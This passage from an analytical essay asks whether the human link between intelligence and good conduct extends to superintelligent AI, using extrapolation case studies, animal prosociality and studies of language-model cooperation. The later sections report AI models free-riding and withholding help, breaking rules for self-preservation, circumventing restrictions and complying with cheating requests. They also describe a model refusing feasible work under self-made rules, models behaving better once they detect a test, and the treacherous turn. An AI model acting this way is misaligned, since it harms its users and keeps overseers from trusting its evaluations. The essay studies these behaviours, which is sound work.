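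Physiology would have ruled out the forecast on either scale. *Female 100 m times will not surpass male times* summarises a 2005 model by De Koning, Seiler and Foster of the power a sprinter must produce. To run 100 metres in 8.08 seconds, women would need to double their power output and men would need to raise theirs by more than half, and neither could add enough muscle to do it.

### Cancer risk at low doses

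Regulators need to know how much cancer a chemical causes at the small doses people receive. Tumours at those doses are too rare to count in a laboratory, so researchers give large doses to animals and extend a curve downwards. For illustration, suppose that an animal's chance of a tumour is

1 − exp(−0.357 × *d*^*k*),

where *d* is the dose as a fraction of the highest dose tested and *k* sets the shape of the curve. Researchers give 50 animals the full dose and 50 others half of it.

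| Shape (*k*) | Expected tumours at full dose | Expected tumours at half dose | Risk at a thousandth of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 8 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 6 | 1 in 89,000 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 1 in 2.8 million |

An experiment of this size could hardly distinguish 8 tumours from 6, and would often fail to distinguish 8 from 4. Yet if a million people received the low dose, the first curve implies about 360 cancers and the last fewer than one.

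*Cancer dose-response extrapolations* notes that several simple models fit high-dose animal data about equally well but give very different risks at low doses. The National Academies give the pesticide chlordane as an example, and say that narrowing the uncertainty will require a better understanding of how low doses affect the way cells change and multiply. In a separate report, a National Academies committee thought the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates of cancer risk could be wrong by a factor of 100,000 or even a million, though that figure includes other sources of error, such as extrapolating from animals to people.

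Theory can help establish the response at low doses when testing more animals can't. Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976) showed that if a chemical adds to a process that already causes some cancers, the response at low doses is a straight line under almost any model. Suppose *k* is 2 and the existing process acts like a background dose *δ* that every animal receives. An extra dose *d* changes the squared term from *δ*² to (*δ* + *d*)², which adds 2*δd* + *d*². When *d* is much smaller than *δ*, the *d*² is negligible and the added risk is proportional to *d*.

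If the existing process gives tumours to 2% of animals, the *k* = 2 estimate of the risk at a thousandth of the dose rises from 1 in 2.8 million to about 1 in 6,000. Knowing that the chemical acts through this process reduces the gap between the *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 curves from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of about two. The result doesn't apply if the chemical acts through a separate process.

The forecast for a superintelligence is harder than a low-dose estimate in one respect, because no measured point lies beyond a machine at +20. A low dose lies between two measured points, since animals that receive none of the chemical show what happens at zero dose. The curves disagree greatly about the ratio of risks, but all of them put the extra risk below 0.04%.

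### Metabolism and language models

Some trends have held well past their original data. In *Body Size and Metabolism* (1932), the physiologist Max Kleiber compared the energy that resting animals use, from birds and rats of about 150 grams to a steer of nearly 700 kg. His results were close to a rule that people now write as

energy use in kilocalories per day = 70 × (mass in kilograms)^0.75.

Under Kleiber's rule, an animal ten times as heavy as another uses about 5.6 times as much energy. This relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and later measurements of mice and elephants fell near the line. A 4,000 kg elephant is about six times as heavy as Kleiber's steer, and the rule predicts its energy use to within a factor of two.

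The rule is not exact. In *Curvature in Metabolic Scaling*, Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues (2010) found that the line for hundreds of mammal species bends slightly upwards on logarithmic axes, so the exponent depends on which sizes of animal a researcher includes. Biologists still argue about why the exponent should be near three quarters. The rule also fails for organisms with a different design. DeLong, Okie and colleagues (2010) found that energy use rises faster than mass in bacteria, and roughly in proportion to mass in larger single-celled organisms. A prediction for bacteria based only on animals, even every animal from mouse to elephant, would have been badly wrong.

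Scaling laws for language models are the best-known recent example of successful extrapolation. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of the computation used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 11%. Some of their trends covered more than seven powers of ten. GPT-3, released later that year, extended the range of computation by about two more powers of ten, and its loss was close to the curve. For GPT-4, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

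These forecasts worked, even without an agreed theory of why the curves have this shape, because the measured range was very wide and the developer kept the method nearly constant. Some of the advice failed when the method changed. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that models sized according to the original laws were too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

The success is also limited to loss. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes a test called hindsight neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on it as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Loss fell smoothly and predictably while this skill got worse and then better. A law about prediction error therefore can't substitute for a law about conduct when forecasting how morally a model will act.

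In 2025 and 2026, the dispute about scaling has been mainly over how much the next tenfold increase in computation is worth. With an exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase cuts loss by about 11%, which users may not notice. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, its largest model when it appeared in February 2025, struck many users as a modest improvement for its price. Developers have also put more of their computation into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the curves look different. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves that level off, and used them to predict the results of longer training runs. The power law for loss is not a reason to expect the same shape in reinforcement learning.

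### Challenger's O-rings

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers had to decide whether to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning, when the forecast was 31°F. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas had damaged some of them on earlier flights. Those earlier flights, damaged or not, had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 81°F. Either decision would rest on a guess about how the O-rings would behave 22 degrees below the coldest previous launch.

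They looked at a graph of the seven flights on which O-rings in these joints had been damaged. The coldest flight had three damaged rings and the warmest, at 75°F, had two. The five in between had one each. The points formed a U, and the group concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. In *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout, Cherry wonders whether they would have read the graph correctly if the warmest flight had had one damaged ring instead of two.

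The graph left out every flight without damage because the people preparing it thought those flights gave no information about the effect of temperature. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident added them. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

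Among the seven flights with ring damage, the correlation between temperature and the number of damaged rings is −0.26, which could easily be chance. Among all 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered, it is −0.56, and Montana State University course notes give a p-value of 0.005 for the slope.

Selecting cases by their outcome causes the same error in arguments about clever people. A list of brilliant criminals, or of scientists who served the Nazis, shows that intelligence and bad conduct can go together. But it leaves out the clever people who behaved well, just as the graph of damaged flights left out the undamaged ones, so it can't show how often clever people behave badly.

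The data from all 23 flights show that cold increases ring damage, but not how much damage to expect at 31°F. A straight line fitted to them predicts about 2.9 damaged rings out of six at that temperature. Montana State University's odds-based curve, the same type used for the Swedish giving rates, gives each ring an 82% chance of damage, or 4.9 damaged rings. At 53°F, both fits predict about 1.5.

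Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure of these joints at 13% or more for a launch at 31°F, and said waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call the step from 53°F to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation" and criticise the earlier curves for relying on a formula outside the sampled temperatures. Their own method lets engineers state how strong they think the temperature effect is, and produces a range of answers.

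The engineers did know something about the mechanism. In its message to NASA, Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, called the temperature data inconclusive but also said that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seal. Thiokol had first recommended in writing against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in the data, but its managers reversed that recommendation. According to the Presidential Commission, the people who made the final decision never heard of the original recommendation. *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

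Thiokol's managers were also extrapolating. Approving a launch at 31°F because there is "no evidence of an effect" of temperature amounts to extending a flat line 22 degrees beyond the data. Predicting how a superintelligence would behave from a zero correlation between IQ and kindness in humans is the same kind of extrapolation.

### The rocket analogy

The online argument about IQ and crime also uses a comparison with rockets. The Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, was safer than the small rockets built by new companies, and small military rockets often explode. Yet no sensible person would hastily build a rocket a hundred times the size of the Saturn V and trust it because larger rockets had been safer. On this view, trusting a superintelligence because smarter people commit fewer crimes is the same mistake.

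The critics reply that we know why bigger rockets are safer. A bigger rocket's explosion costs more, so its builders spend more on testing. The critics see no similar explanation for the human trend, since nobody tests clever brains more than others.

The answer is right about rockets, and comparing the Soviet N1 with the Saturn V is a fairly clean test. NASA fired the Saturn V's complete first stage on the ground before flying it. The N1 was nearly as heavy, but its builders never did this. The N1 failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972, while the Saturn V flew 13 times without exploding.

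But this makes the analogy stronger. The size trend held only where testing came with size, and the hundredfold rocket in the analogy was built hastily without testing. If something similar explains the human trend, we would need to check whether it comes with intelligence in machines too. If we don't know the explanation, we still need to check, but we don't know what to check for.

The human trend also has two proposed explanations. A clever person can often find a lawful but complicated solution where someone else would see only a criminal one, and usually has a better job to lose. Under both explanations, lawful conduct depends on a society that rewards ability, as a rocket's reliability depends on its testing budget. Neither is as well established as the explanation for rockets.

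The critics have a point about how much the analogy proves. We have good physical reasons to distrust the giant rocket. With the Saturn V's proportions and a hundred times its mass, it would weigh nearly as much as the Empire State Building, and its engines would have to produce about 4.6 times as much thrust per square metre of its base. No comparable law requires good conduct to fail at +20. The rocket example shows that a reliable trend can be a bad reason for trust, which is enough for the original argument, but it doesn't make the human trend likely to reverse.

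### The human trend against these cases

King and Zeng's check, which divides a forecast's distance from the data by the width of the data, also works for these cases. The table uses powers of ten for metabolism, language models and rockets.

| Relationship | Measured range | Forecast for | Distance beyond the data, in range widths | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolic rate and mass | 0.15 to 680 kg | 4,000 kg | 0.2 | Roughly held |
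| Loss and computation (GPT-3) | About 7 powers of ten | 2 more powers of ten | 0.3 | Held |
| Rocket size and safety | 10 kg to 3,000 tonnes | 300,000 tonnes | 0.4 | Nobody has tried |
| Height and basketball | 1.60 to 2.31 m | 2.72 m | 0.6 | Broke |
| Temperature and O-ring damage | 53 to 81°F | 31°F | 0.8 | Fatal failure |
| Year and sprint times | 1900 to 2004 | 2156 | 1.5 | Drifting by 2024 |
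| Intelligence and conduct | −3 to +3 SDs | +20 SDs | 2.8 | Unknown |

Of these relationships, the human trend is extended furthest beyond its data. The comparison even understates the distance, because the Swedish bands separate people only between about −1.75 and +1.75, and +20 is about five times the width of that range past its upper end. Seven hand-picked cases can't establish how far a trend can safely be extended, and the rocket case shows that even a short extension can fail.

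The distances also depend on the scale. In kilograms, an elephant is nearly five widths beyond Kleiber's steer, which would make his rule the farthest extrapolation in the table. The logarithmic scale is the fair one because energy use followed a straight line on it across a 4,500-fold range of mass. A machine at +5 SDs would be only 0.3 widths past the human range, about as far as GPT-3 was past its data, but this is little reassurance because no scale of intelligence has comparable evidence behind it.

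A close fit to past data doesn't protect a forecast much either. Straight lines explained about four fifths or more of the variation in sprint times, and the forecast still drifted from the actual times within 20 years. Intelligence explains about 2% of the variation in self-rated altruism among Swedish men, so we know less about the human trend before extending it than the sprint forecasters knew about theirs.

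Knowing the mechanism helped most when the data couldn't distinguish between curves. It settled the case for a straight line at low doses for chemicals that add to an existing process, and it should have settled the argument about cold rubber. The mechanisms proposed for the human trend lead to different forecasts beyond the human range. If learning requires cooperation, as Railton suggests, the trend might hold for any mind that learns. If intelligence mostly helps people carry out good intentions, the trend will hold only for minds that have such intentions. Showing which mechanism is right would give better grounds for a forecast than data on another million conscripts.

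The success of the scaling laws suggests that extrapolation doesn't always require a known mechanism if the conditions stay the same. OpenAI's larger models came from nearly the same recipe as the smaller ones, and Kleiber's later data still came from animals. But Wadlow's height came from a disease, and women's running times had been falling during a burst of new opportunities that was ending. A machine would differ from the people in the Swedish registers in what it is made of, how it learned, whether anyone raised it and whether the law could be enforced against it. Extending the correlation to machines is therefore more like extending Kleiber's relationship to bacteria than to elephants.

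A machine at +20 is therefore outside both the range and the conditions in which the human trend was measured, and nobody has yet confirmed a mechanism that could make up for either difference.

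## Evidence from animals and AI systems

The trend in the Swedish registers comes only from people, but researchers can also study other animals and AI systems. Other animals cover part of the range of intelligence below ours, and AI systems vary widely in ability and learn differently from us. If intelligence led to good conduct in minds generally, we would expect some sign of it in both groups.

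### Helping among animals

Biologists usually count an act as prosocial only if the helper gives up little or nothing. In the group service test, an animal can work a device that delivers food to other members of its group but none to itself. Judith Burkart and colleagues ran this test on 15 primate species in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014). *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* reports that the best predictor of how much a species helped was allomaternal care, the care of infants by animals other than their mothers. In *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, Burkart (2015) puts humans at the top along with the callitrichids, a family of small South American monkeys that raise their young together.

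Marmosets belong to that family, and their brains are roughly a fiftieth the size of a chimpanzee's. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* reports that in captive tests they may share up to 80% of the food they obtain, and that they often call infants over to take it. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports that bonobos, one of our closest relatives, showed none in either the group service test or a test that lets an animal choose whether a partner is also fed. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists chimpanzees and ravens among the species that have not helped in experiments, and rats, dogs and African grey parrots among those that have. This division does not match a ranking of the species by intelligence.

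Shared child care doesn't fully explain which species help either. Cotton-top tamarins and meerkats both raise their young cooperatively, yet they are among the species that didn't help. The magpie study also reports the criticism that, apart from humans, every cooperative breeder in the primate sample came from the callitrichid family. The callitrichids may all have inherited their helpfulness from one ancestor, in which case they count as a single case. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has proposed that helpfulness comes instead from depending on one another to find food. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* points out that this is hard to test in primates, because few of them hunt in groups.

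In the best-known comparison of animals' mental abilities, *The evolution of self-control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues tested the self-control of 567 animals from 36 species. In one of the two tasks, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of reaching straight for the visible food. *The comparative science of "self-control"* reports that absolute brain volume best predicted success and that a species' social group size predicted little. Brain size relative to body size had no strong link with the scores, according to *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, so the result depends on which measure of brain size a researcher uses.

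Some birds are exceptions. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018) found that great tits passed the cylinder test 80% of the time, close to the scores of apes, although their brains are 0.1% the volume of a chimpanzee's. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports a similar result for crows and their relatives.

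Self-control is one of the proposed routes from intelligence to good conduct in people. MacLean and colleagues measured self-control in animals but not helping, so the closest evidence comes from comparing their results with those of the helping tests. Apes and ravens are among the animals with the most self-control, yet chimpanzees, bonobos and ravens are among those that failed to help. *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics* found that young ravens seldom gave useful tokens to other ravens when the giver gained nothing. Self-control doesn't seem to make these animals want to feed others.

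The self-control data give a second reason for caution, because a trend within one species may not hold between species. In the 36-species comparison, species with more varied diets scored better. But *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes a study of common pheasants in which the birds with wider diets scored worse. The human correlation between intelligence and moral conduct is also a trend within one species, so the trend across different kinds of mind may have a different direction.

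Animal evidence is weak because the tests mostly involve food, the same species can pass one test and fail another, and animals provide no evidence about minds above the human range. Still, a straight line fitted to human data predicts steadily worse conduct as intelligence falls, and marmosets behave better than it predicts.

### Cooperation between language models

Language models allow a more controlled comparison, since a researcher can have models of different ability play the same game hundreds of times. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares two models from each of four developers, one that answers directly and one that first reasons at length, which makes models better at mathematics and planning. Each model played six games, 100 times each. One was a single-round public goods game with four players, in which a model had to contribute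 all its points or none.

OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 games, and its reasoning model o1 contributed in 20. The count fell from 100 to 2 for Google's pair of models and from 23 to 0 for DeepSeek's, but only from 99 to 93 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason in steps, and with 15 steps its cooperation rate fell to 33%. This is stronger evidence that reasoning lowers cooperation, because the model's knowledge and training were the same in both conditions.

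Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but the group as a whole earned less.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with an option to punish. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another, and decided how many tokens to contribute. In the human experiment on which the game was modelled, participants contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason at length, contributed 18.7 and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and 69% of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer.

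These games may partly measure something other than selfishness. Textbooks call keeping your points the rational move, and a model trained to find correct answers may treat the game as an exam question. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) avoided this problem by telling every model to maximise the group's total revenue and making help free. Ten copies of a model held different pieces of information and needed one another's pieces to complete tasks.

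OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfect play would have, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. When software made every request and o3 only had to answer, it reached 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99% in the same condition.

Across the study's eight models, the correlation between general ability and group performance was 0.16. That is close to the human figures, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so a strong link in either direction remains possible. The study does show that a capable model can withhold free help from a group it has been told to serve.

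*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models scored similarly on coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions of the prisoner's dilemma. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

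Most of the results that favour capable models come from tests of cooperation. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models 69 to 72%. Google's rate rose from 8% to 57% over successive generations. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Some of the gap between small and large models may come from the study's design, because the nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, while the others also played one another.

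The table sets weaker and stronger models from the same developer side by side.

| Study and measure | Weaker model or setting | Stronger model or setting |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado, one-shot public goods game | GPT-4o: 96% | o1: 20% |
| Li and Shirado, same game | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99% | With extended thinking: 93% |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, tokens given out of 20 | o3-mini, low reasoning: 9.3 | o3-mini, high reasoning: 12.6 (one run) |
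| Yadav and colleagues, share of perfect play | o3-mini: 50% | o3: 17% |
| Yadav and colleagues, share of perfect play | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 31% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 79% |
| Affonso, cooperation rate | Claude Haiku 4.5: about 40% | Claude Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
| Affonso, cooperation rate | GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% | GPT-5.4: 48% |

The stronger model cooperates more in four rows and less in three. The rows are a selection, so the count means little, but a reader of only one of these papers could easily form a confident and wrong idea of the trend.

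Older comparisons are just as mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the prisoner's dilemma, while the later Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate. Cooperation can also depend on how many past rounds a model sees. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80, while three other models stayed at about 100%.

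Average rates can also hide the difference in motive that matters most for a forecast. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% typically for people. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may just not apply the logic of the last round. Gemini's pattern is what the lawfulness model predicts of a mind that behaves well as long as it benefits from doing so. Through round nine, an observer could not have distinguished the two motives with any confidence.

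### Harmful conduct in successive models

Outside games, *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) put ten model variants into scenarios that tempted them to break rules, for example to serve somebody's interests or to preserve themselves. Misconduct rates ranged from 22% to 98%, and eight of the ten were above 65%. Strong models such as Gemini 3 Flash tended to get around a restriction in several steps, while smaller Qwen models broke it directly. The paper concludes that greater capability changed the form of the misconduct without removing it. Affonso cites a study by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat 79 to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for human agents.

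Developers run the same tests on each new model and publish the results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, compares it with Claude Opus 5, which it surpasses in coding, mathematics and long professional tasks. Its conduct improved in some areas and got worse in others:

- It handled long conversations about biological weapons better, but conversations about surveillance and influence operations worse.
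- Its rate of harmless answers to single questions was slightly lower, mainly on illegal drugs.
- In coding and computer-use tests without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, and helped with legitimate security work at the highest.

The last result may reflect a developer's choice to make the model refuse less in general, which would also make it refuse fewer bad requests. Anthropic still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

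The next release, Mythos 5.2, regressed in a different way. It came out in November and left feasible programming work unfinished in 6 to 13% of repeated test sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1, according to a report on the Russian site iXBT, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). An Anthropic representative said complaints about unfinished work might come from excessive caution, with the model sticking too strictly to rules it had made up for itself. A trend of smarter models behaving better would not have predicted this regression. It is a failure of diligence more than of kindness, and changing the instructions reduced it.

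### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a different question about stronger models. When they fail, do they fail the same way each time, as a mind pursuing the wrong goal would, or unpredictably? They put the same questions to a model at least 30 times each and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Here, "error-incoherence" means the share of error due to variance.

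Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.30 is bias² and 0.10 is variance. Its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 25%. A larger model might have an error of 0.10, of which 0.04 is bias² and 0.06 is variance. Its incoherence is 60%, although both its bias² and its variance are lower.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and knowledge quizzes, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence increased as the reasoning got longer. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, though the results were noisy, less consistent errors on the hardest. They suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, the treacherous turn would be less likely, because it requires a model to follow a plan consistently for a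 long time.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments, and that a superhuman mind could score as highly incoherent just because its few remaining errors varied. One of the researchers replied that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* says the experiments are not enough to establish the main conclusion.

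The finding about long reasoning looks better supported than the one about size, since it also held when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. But most of the scores are for exam answers and code, so they are little evidence of whether a stronger model treats people better.

### Why a trend across models is hard to read

Developers train conduct directly, and they have more reason to do so in models that could cause more harm. A simple calculation shows what this does to the trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step up in capability would by itself make conduct 0.1 SDs worse. Suppose also that developers add one unit of conduct training at each step, and that each unit improves conduct by 0.3 SDs. The observed trend is

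−0.1 + 0.3 = +0.2 SDs per step.

A researcher who compared the released models would see a slope like the one in the opening illustration and might attribute it to intelligence. If developers stopped adding training, each further increase in intelligence would make conduct worse.

Training can change a model's conduct with little effect on its ability. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers further trained two open models on text written in the voice of a malicious character. The models' misconduct spread to unrelated subjects, but their scores on a standard knowledge test hardly changed. Commercial products can also differ in this way. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two products are the same underlying model, and that the only difference is that Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Two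 equally intelligent products therefore respond differently to some dangerous requests.

Tests of honesty have the opposite problem, because a more capable model can score higher without being more honest. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that researchers often measure deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by comparing a model's answer with a reference answer, so a model that doesn't know the right answer will look dishonest. The paper flags a comparison as suspect when a retrained model's ability has dropped by more than 5 percentage points.

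Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose two models each misbehave in 20% of real cases. The weaker one never notices that it is being tested, while the stronger one notices half the time and then behaves perfectly. The measured misconduct rate would be 20% for the weaker model and 10% for the stronger one, so the stronger model would wrongly appear more moral. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limits that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and that their propensities might change suddenly with scale.

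Finally, language models learn from human writing, so they are not an independent sample of possible minds. If stronger models turned out kinder, they might just be better at reproducing the pattern found in humans. Their training data also includes writing about the games used to test them. Li and Shirado didn't tell the models how many rounds there would be, partly because the models may have learned from published research that cooperation is the best policy in a repeated game.

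### What a wider range settles

The wider range does provide evidence on how much conduct varies among minds of similar ability, which the human data left open. The optimist's figure of 1 in 830 for a machine at +20 assumed that machines vary around the line only as much as people do. Affonso's models had similar strategic skill but differed 48-fold in cooperation, and the difference depended on the developer. This makes a larger scatter among machines more plausible, but it doesn't show how much larger. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how much individual people vary in the same games.

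This evidence also counts against any theory that intelligence brings cooperation. Railton's idea that learning depends on cooperative dispositions could still be true of children, but it is harder to apply to o3, which learned a great deal and then withheld information from its own copies that it could have shared at no loss to itself.

The slope between capability and moral conduct in AI systems is still unknown. To measure it, a developer would have to train models of widely different sizes by nearly the same recipe, as in scaling-law research, give each the same conduct training, and test them in situations they could not distinguish from real use. Hägele and colleagues came nearest to this with the Qwen3 family, but they scored quiz answers rather than conduct. Even a good series would describe only one recipe, and its slope might not hold for others, since OpenAI's small models went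 from cooperating half the time to almost never within a few generations.
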